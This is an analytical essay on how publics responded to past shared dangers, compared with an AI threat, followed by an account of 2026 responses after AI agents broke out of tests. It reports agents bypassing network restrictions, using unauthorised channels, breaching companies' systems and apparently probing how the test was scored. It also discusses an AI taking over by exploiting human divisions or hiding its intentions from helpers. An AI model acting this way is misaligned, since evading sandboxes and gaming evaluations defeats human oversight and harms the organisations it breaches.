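COVID-19 threatened Americans in both parties, and at first they agreed on a great deal. The Senate approved a relief package worth about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0 in March 2020. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, about nine in ten Americans thought closing schools was necessary, and 71 per cent said the same about most businesses. But the public hardly rallied behind President Donald Trump. His approval in Gallup's polls rose from 44 to 49 per cent, and only 13 per cent of Democrats approved of him.

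Democrats and Republicans were already divided over the danger in mid-March, when 59 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans told Pew that the virus was a major threat to the population's health. By July the gap had widened, with the figures at 85 and 46 per cent. Trump played down the danger and pressed states to reopen, while Democratic governors usually kept restrictions for longer, and wearing a mask became a sign of party loyalty.

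During the Covid-19 pandemic, people took their party's side even when it put their own lives at risk. By September 2021, 90 per cent of Democrats but only 58 per cent of Republicans told the health research organisation KFF that they'd had at least one dose of a vaccine. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio with the number expected in normal times. Before every adult could get a vaccine, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates after adjustment for age and other factors. From May to December 2021, the rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans. The researchers didn't have individual vaccination records, so they couldn't prove that refusing vaccines caused the difference, but the timing suggests it did.

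Leaders couldn't easily reverse the division. Trump's government had funded rapid vaccine development, yet some of his supporters booed him in August 2021 when he recommended getting vaccinated. A politician who spent years calling AI risk a hoax might have the same trouble persuading followers that it had become real.

Division also grew in countries that had started more united. New Zealand kept the virus out for long periods, and the governing Labour Party won half the vote in October 2020. In February 2022, protesters against vaccine mandates began an occupation of parliament's grounds that lasted more than three weeks. Most New Zealanders had complied with the rules, but those who lost their jobs over the mandates had a strong reason to resent them.

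AI resembles COVID-19 in that people depend on experts to assess the danger, and precautions burden people before anyone can see what they have prevented. COVID-19 killed only a small share of those it infected, so people could reasonably argue about whether closing schools was worth it. There would be less room for that argument if the threat were extinction. But health authorities counted COVID-19 deaths every day, while a danger from AI might not produce such visible evidence, and people use AI for work and companionship. A disputed AI danger could therefore divide people more than COVID-19 did.

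### The nuclear freeze

Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a human-made danger that many thought could end humanity. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. Activists put this simple demand to town meetings across New England. President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war helped them gain support.

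In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, voters approved a nuclear weapons freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. National polls usually found about 70 per cent in favour. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze.

The movement then shrank almost as quickly as it had grown. Reagan offered alternatives, including negotiated cuts and missile defence, which let people oppose the arms race without supporting a freeze. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, but surveys found little change in their views on nuclear policy. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, so many voters who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about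 other issues.

Support for a nuclear freeze was also less solid than it looked, because many supporters changed their minds when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat. Reagan claimed that foreign agents were manipulating the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. Campaigners for a halt to AI would probably face the same two objections about China, that it might cheat and that its agents were manipulating the movement.

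The superpowers never agreed to the freeze, but Congress, where the movement had allies, limited deployment of the new MX missile to 50 instead of the 100 Reagan wanted. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives anti-nuclear protest much of the credit for the change in Reagan's policy. Others give more weight to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. The movement may well have helped even though it didn't win a freeze.

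A halt to AI would need the same kind of agreement between rivals, but it would be harder to achieve in other ways. Only a few governments owned nuclear weapons, and citizens gave up nothing useful when their country stopped building them, whereas a halt to AI would deprive companies and their customers of future benefits. Everyone also knew from Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do, but no comparable disaster has shown people what a halt to AI would prevent.

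### Collaboration in occupied Europe

Some people sided with Nazi Germany after it conquered their country. Ideological collaborators wanted Germany to win because they shared its hatred of communism, democracy or Jews, and several thousand Frenchmen volunteered to fight in German uniform. Opportunists wanted money, a better job or revenge on a neighbour. Many officials cooperated because they thought they could protect their country from something worse. One person could have several of these motives.

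Committed supporters of the Nazis were a small minority, but their number grew once Germany had won. The Dutch Nazi party had roughly 30,000 members before the invasion of 1940 and about 100,000 at its peak, a little over 1 per cent of the population. Some later members may have hidden their sympathies earlier, but others probably joined because it had become safe or profitable. Many more people neither joined the Nazis nor actively resisted them. The historian Robert Paxton estimated that only about 2 per cent of French adults took an active part in the Resistance.

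*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2021) uses a list of 95,314 names to investigate where French collaborators came from. In 1916 the French army rotated regiments through the battle of Verdun. Some happened to serve there while Philippe Pétain was in direct command, from late February to 1 May, and others served later under different generals. Pétain became a national hero and, in 1940, head of the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany.

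Municipalities whose regiments had served under Pétain later produced about 7 per cent more collaborators per head than similar places whose regiments had served at Verdun under other generals. The increase was similar for fascist parties, German forces, paramilitary groups and economic collaboration. The published version of *Heroes and Villains* reports that the effect extended beyond the veterans. These municipalities had also moved to the right before the Second World War. The paper concludes that heroes can make extreme behaviour seem legitimate.

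The effect is small in absolute terms because few people collaborated. The list covers about 24 people in every 10,000, and a 7 per cent increase would raise that to about 26. The study compares places, so it can't show which individuals collaborated or why.

Historians dispute the data, and Gelman (2024) summarises their objections in *Heroes and villains*. By 1916 the army had mixed men from different regions, so many of a regiment's soldiers no longer came from its home area. The historians found that only 10 per cent of the young infantrymen from Châteauroux who had died by the end of that year were in the town's own regiment. The list of collaborators also names only 9,403 of one fascist party's estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members.

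Cagé and colleagues reply that the mixing of soldiers would make the study underestimate Pétain's influence. Gelman, a statistician, points out that it would also make a real effect harder to distinguish from other regional differences. He also suggests that collaborators in some places may have been more likely to end up on the list. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much Pétain mattered. It is still plausible that a trusted hero could make collaboration respectable, and a popular leader or admired scientist could do the same by vouching for a hostile AI.

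Occupied Europe resembles an AI takeover most closely after the threatening side seems to have won. But most French people, unlike Jews and others the Nazis set out to murder, could expect to survive a German victory. An AI that intended to kill everyone would have to hide that intention from its helpers or convince them that they would be spared.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Local rivalries can help an invader even when few people admire him. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The people of Tlaxcala, a state surrounded by the Aztec Empire and often at war with it, fought him for several weeks and then allied with him. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them Tlaxcalans.

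The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to side with the Spaniards. The Aztecs were a familiar enemy, while the Spaniards were few and useful in battle. Tlaxcala gained privileges under Spanish rule, including considerable self-government, but the Crown didn't keep all its promises. Epidemics killed most of the Tlaxcalans over the following century.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group behind *AI 2027*, used this conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. His other two examples are Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that these men gained great power with small forces because they had somewhat better technology, useful experience and skill at exploiting local divisions. If he is right, an AI might be able to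 take over without being strong enough to defeat all of humanity at once.

Many historians would object to treating the Spaniards as the main actors. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that the usual story exaggerates what a few Spaniards achieved and neglects their African and indigenous allies. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, they were using Cortés to defeat the Aztecs. Smallpox also mattered because it killed many of the capital's defenders, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Other historians, such as Camilla Townsend, give more weight to Spanish steel, ships and horses.

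Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four members of his expedition reached Mexico alive. Conquest by a small force is possible but not the usual result. The Portuguese example supports Kokotajlo's argument, because disease didn't weaken Portugal's opponents as it did Mexico's people. But Albuquerque held ports rather than an empire on land, and he, Cortés and Pizarro all represented states that could send more ships.

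These objections make the precedent more relevant to how publics would respond. If the Tlaxcalans acted for their own reasons, a newcomer can win allies without deceiving them about everything, as long as it is useful enough against an enemy they already fear. A government that feared a rival country could ally with an AI for the same reason.

The Tlaxcalans also had no reason to think of themselves and the Aztecs as one people facing a common invader. The Spaniards brought the category "Indian" with them. People today have a concept of humanity, and many have heard warnings about AI. That should make it easier to recognise such a bargain as dangerous, although a government that expected to lose a war might accept it anyway.

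### What favoured unity and what undid it

People united most readily when the danger was sudden and easy to see. The London passengers knew at once that they shared a problem, while Centralia's residents argued for years about whether there was a problem at all. A clear enemy also helped unite people in the United States in 2001 and in Ukraine in 2022. After a sudden AI attack, people might still disagree about who the enemy was.

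Sudden, visible threats didn't unite the public without leaders whom people trusted. The 2021 Kabul airport attack was sudden and had a clear enemy, but Republicans immediately blamed Biden. After the September 11 attacks, Democrats supported Bush despite his disputed election victory, partly because their own leaders told them to. COVID-19 arrived quickly, but the parties disagreed about it from the start. The public's response to a threat from AI probably depends a great deal on whether politicians have already committed themselves to opposing positions.

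Unity weakened when it became burdensome, especially if some people bore more of the burden than others. This happened on a small scale in York and on a much larger scale during the pandemic. Supporting the freeze movement was less of a burden, yet the movement still declined once supporters had other ways to express the same fear. Unity seems to weaken most over time when people think the danger is receding or begin to see it as normal. The fall in trust in Zelensky suggests that unity can also weaken over time while the danger remains.

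Old divisions affected whom people feared most. The Tlaxcalans feared the Aztecs more than the Spaniards, and some French conservatives preferred German rule to a communist revolution. For AI, the comparable division is between rival states, and it is already deep. A public could agree that AI was dangerous and still support building it if people thought a rival country with better AI was more dangerous.

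## What people and governments did after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes how they bypassed network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of both companies' systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

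On 30 July Anthropic said that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools, until it had better safeguards.

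These months show how people respond to a warning about AI rather than to an attack. Nobody died in the break-ins, most people noticed no damage, and experts still disagreed about what the incidents meant. There is also no control group to show how much of the response the break-ins caused. Americans were arguing about data centres and electricity bills in the same months and were about to vote in the midterm elections, so some of what they did would have happened anyway.

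### Company heads and their employees

Employees of AI companies were among the first people to act together. More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI laboratories signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a "real risk" that AI could advance beyond humanity's ability to understand or control it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate how fast they advance, and support cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

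Three competitors had endorsed the same idea within days, which is more agreement than models of racing firms would predict. But a company can let evaluators in without falling far behind, whereas slowing down alone would help its rivals. Amodei and Altman made firm promises only about the evaluators, and each still needed the other companies to slow down too.

Mark Zuckerberg didn't join them. On 15 September he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. By November his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much closer to Amodei. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay of 22 November in which Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path". Wang and Zuckerberg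 don't necessarily disagree, because someone can take the danger seriously and still want each company to handle it separately.

While Altman called for a slower pace, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, the political committee that opposes strict AI rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Brockman later backed out of giving it another $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. This is one of the few cases in which pressure from below visibly changed what a powerful person did. The employees were angry about the committee's campaign against Alex Bores, who lost his primary in June, so the July attack may have had little to do with Brockman's decision.

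### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

Political opponents called for curbs on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington on 15 September. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes nearly 300 people listening to Sanders, a socialist senator, and then to Bannon, a nationalist who once advised President Trump. Religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots also took part.

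Sanders and Bannon both attacked the heads of the AI companies, but they wanted different things. Sanders announced that he and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar planned to introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. He also hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who told the audience "We're not doomers," wanted to stop exchanging chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

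Their positions could just about coexist, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while treating each other's scientists as potential spies. But a treaty on AI would probably need inspectors and some shared technical knowledge, and Bannon's supporters might think both would help China. The two men shared an opponent but had not agreed on what to do about him. The alliance could still grow, because many voters in both parties want more regulation.

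In *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site, a small far-left publication, attacked Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and Amy Kremer, who organised a rally on the day of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. It called the event an alliance with the "fascist right". One hostile article can't show how many union members objected, but anyone who wants a movement that spans left and right will have to persuade supporters to tolerate such joint appearances.

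### Washington

Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) described how the heads of AI companies wanted a slowdown while the president wanted to speed up.

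Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a milder line, telling CNN that he supported guardrails but that companies, rather than Congress, should be responsible for safety. He said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress hurried to regulate. The bill that House leaders put forward that week, the Ratepayer Protection Act, was meant to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres and did not address agents that escape their tests.

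On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but the government can't enforce the agreement. Two weeks earlier Trump had wanted no guardrails other than himself, and now he was asking companies to police themselves. This was a real change in tone, but the companies could still decide how much to concede, even though several of them had asked for binding rules.

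He had not changed his mind about regulation by November. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it, according to VOA. He also said AI had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it.

### Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That wording doesn't suggest China was preparing to stop developing AI, though a government can want both to advance AI and to make it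 safer.

The American aims were also modest. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. Such a channel could matter a great deal if an AI system spread across borders and each government suspected the other of launching it, but it wouldn't make either country build less capable AI.

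After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two governments left this out of their written statements, so other countries can't check exactly what they agreed. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, welcomed the principle but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions humans must make themselves.

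Even so, the two governments most able to race each other had found something to discuss within three months of the Hugging Face attack. The history of the nuclear freeze suggests that such talks can lead to limits years later. They can also let leaders look responsible while they continue to race.

### Protesters and volunteers

Campaign groups grew quickly from a very low base. PauseAI, a federation of groups in 17 countries, wants to halt advanced AI development. It was getting roughly 50 new volunteers a week before the Hugging Face attack, about 100 a week afterwards, and 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

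The largest jump therefore followed an insider's warning rather than the break-in. Coxon said plainly that people might die, whereas the agents had attacked a company that most people had never heard of. But his warning came after a summer of alarming news and might have had much less effect a year earlier. The numbers also come from PauseAI, which has an interest in looking popular. Its British director, Joseph Miller, said that handing out leaflets in London had never been easier, though many who stopped to talk worried about schools and careless office work, while younger people were more likely to mention "killing everyone".

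Far fewer people marched than the polls on extinction might suggest. In February, before any of the incidents, PauseAI (2026) called a London march of just over 300 people the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. In September, protesters marched from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to Anthropic's and then to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports dozens of protesters, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen at what was apparently the same protest. A technology conference next to Anthropic's offices drew about 43,000 people to the city that week.

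The Stop the AI Race movement brought about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November and announced rallies in about 20 cities worldwide, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. Five days later, other protesters gathered as Anthropic went public. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reports several arrests in New York.

| Date in 2026 | Place | People | Main demand | Source |
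|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | More than 300 | Company heads should back a pause | PauseAI |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen, or "dozens" | A pause and a global treaty | Torrez; Africanews |
| 14 November | San Francisco | About 150 | A US–China treaty against superintelligence | enikos.gr |
| 19 November | New York | About 30 | A freeze on AI, along with an end to wars and immigration raids | Elbadil |
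| 19 November | San Francisco | About 90 | Stricter national rules and a ban on AI that improves itself | Elbadil |
| Autumn | London | Hundreds | An immediate pause | Yeni Şafak |

San Francisco's protests grew during the autumn, but London's later march was roughly similar in size to the one in February. No protest in either city came close to the size of the 1982 nuclear freeze protest. Nobody had yet organised a protest against AI in Croatia, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*.

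Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told a reporter outside OpenAI that only a treaty would work, because any company or country that slowed down alone would lose the lead. Davis also called today's AI very clever and pointed to a protest sign made with its help, which suggests that some people who fear future AI are still willing to use current AI.

Some of the new activists preferred disruption. Pull The Plug, a British group that started in January, had about 300 members by October, most of them between 20 and 40. Formosa Deportiva describes four of them interrupting a London dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. One of the four, Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, had never done anything like it. She had joined after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and she wanted to show others that they weren't powerless. Campaigners hope many people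 will move from fear of catastrophe to action as she did, but hers is a single case.

Pull The Plug's own appeal is much broader. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to a London march on 5 December and stresses misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage. People can join a climate, anti-racist, trade union or student bloc. This may attract many who don't worry about extinction, but it could also put off conservatives who do.

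Opposition to data centres drew in people who might never join an AI group. Action to Protect Rural Scotland is a century-old charity best known for defending the countryside around towns. Its list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Its supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, said that data centres give protesters something physical to oppose.

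### Violence and its timing

The most serious attacks on people connected with AI came before the break-ins. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) summarises a study of two of them by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. In one, on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

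Four days later, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he told guards he meant to burn the building and kill the people in it. Police identified him as Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. He was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. Neither this attack nor the earlier one killed anyone. The think tank classed both as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them.

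In September, about ten people smashed windows and painted graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and damaged a nearby AI company, according to iXBT's *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»* (2026). One message was "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without charge. The police account does not link the vandalism to fear of extinction.

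Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail sentence on 14 August 2026 for helping to chain OpenAI's doors shut. Many people believe she was the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest. The protest took place in February 2025, before the break-ins, so it was not a response to them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified in her defence, but the jury rejected her argument that the danger from AI had made the blockade necessary.

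Campaigners disagree about breaking the law. Fournes called disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive", because AI companies could then describe the whole movement as criminal and turn the public against it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expects more violence if people's demands for a say over AI go unanswered. If both are right, a frustrated minority could damage the movement just as it gains support.

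### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits part of their success to voters' anger over data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) calls the result a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. It cites Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio, both after campaigning on unease about data centres.

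Candidates had decided that the subject would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Between 2020 and 2024, it counted only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies. Campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so advertisements are better evidence of voters' feelings than speeches are. But Tech Oversight itself campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep doing so. The most common advertisements linked the companies to living costs or corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself.

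Voters had other reasons to choose Democrats, including an unpopular president and the economy, which they ranked as their top issue. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but so many people shared this view that it doesn't show what decided their votes. The results of races with heavy AI-related spending don't show this either. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, but many had safe seats and little record on AI. Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed 17, of whom 10 won. Miller and colleagues note that both groups mostly stayed out of the general election.

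The votes on data centres are easier to interpret because people were deciding a specific question. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict them. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. The institute generally opposes regulation, but its caution is fair. A town that refuses a data centre may push it to another town, and its voters may have been thinking about water and electricity.

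The result could make AI a more partisan issue, since Democrats have now won by campaigning on it and will want to do so again. Some Republicans who could prevent this also did well. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, backed state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed a law on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

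New federal laws will need such people, because a bill on AI requires 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes regulation. Once the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and demand documents without those votes or his signature, and Senator Ed Markey has promised the companies many subpoenas. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, argued after Wang's essay that a pause and a ban on superintelligence "can't wait until 2027".

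### Promises and binding decisions

By late November, most of the decisions with legal force were local restrictions on data centres. Cities can enforce those, but nobody can enforce the White House accord, the understanding between Trump and Xi, or the company heads' support for a slower pace. The Sanders and Casar bill would bind everyone if it passed, but like any other bill it needs 60 votes in the Senate.

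Some companies changed what they were doing. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced the much broader pause. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved a model planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its permitted limits in tests. These decisions cost OpenAI commercially, which makes them more convincing than a signature. But they apply only to OpenAI's own models, and the company can reverse them whenever it judges its safeguards good enough, so they fall short of an industry agreement to build less.

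Investors didn't behave as though a halt was coming. Anthropic warned them in the autumn that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". According to Elbadil, the company then raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market launch in history, and its shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued it at up to $2 trillion. Anthropic plans to spend the money on developing more Claude models. Amodei can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone, but his company now has far more money to race with if the others don't agree.
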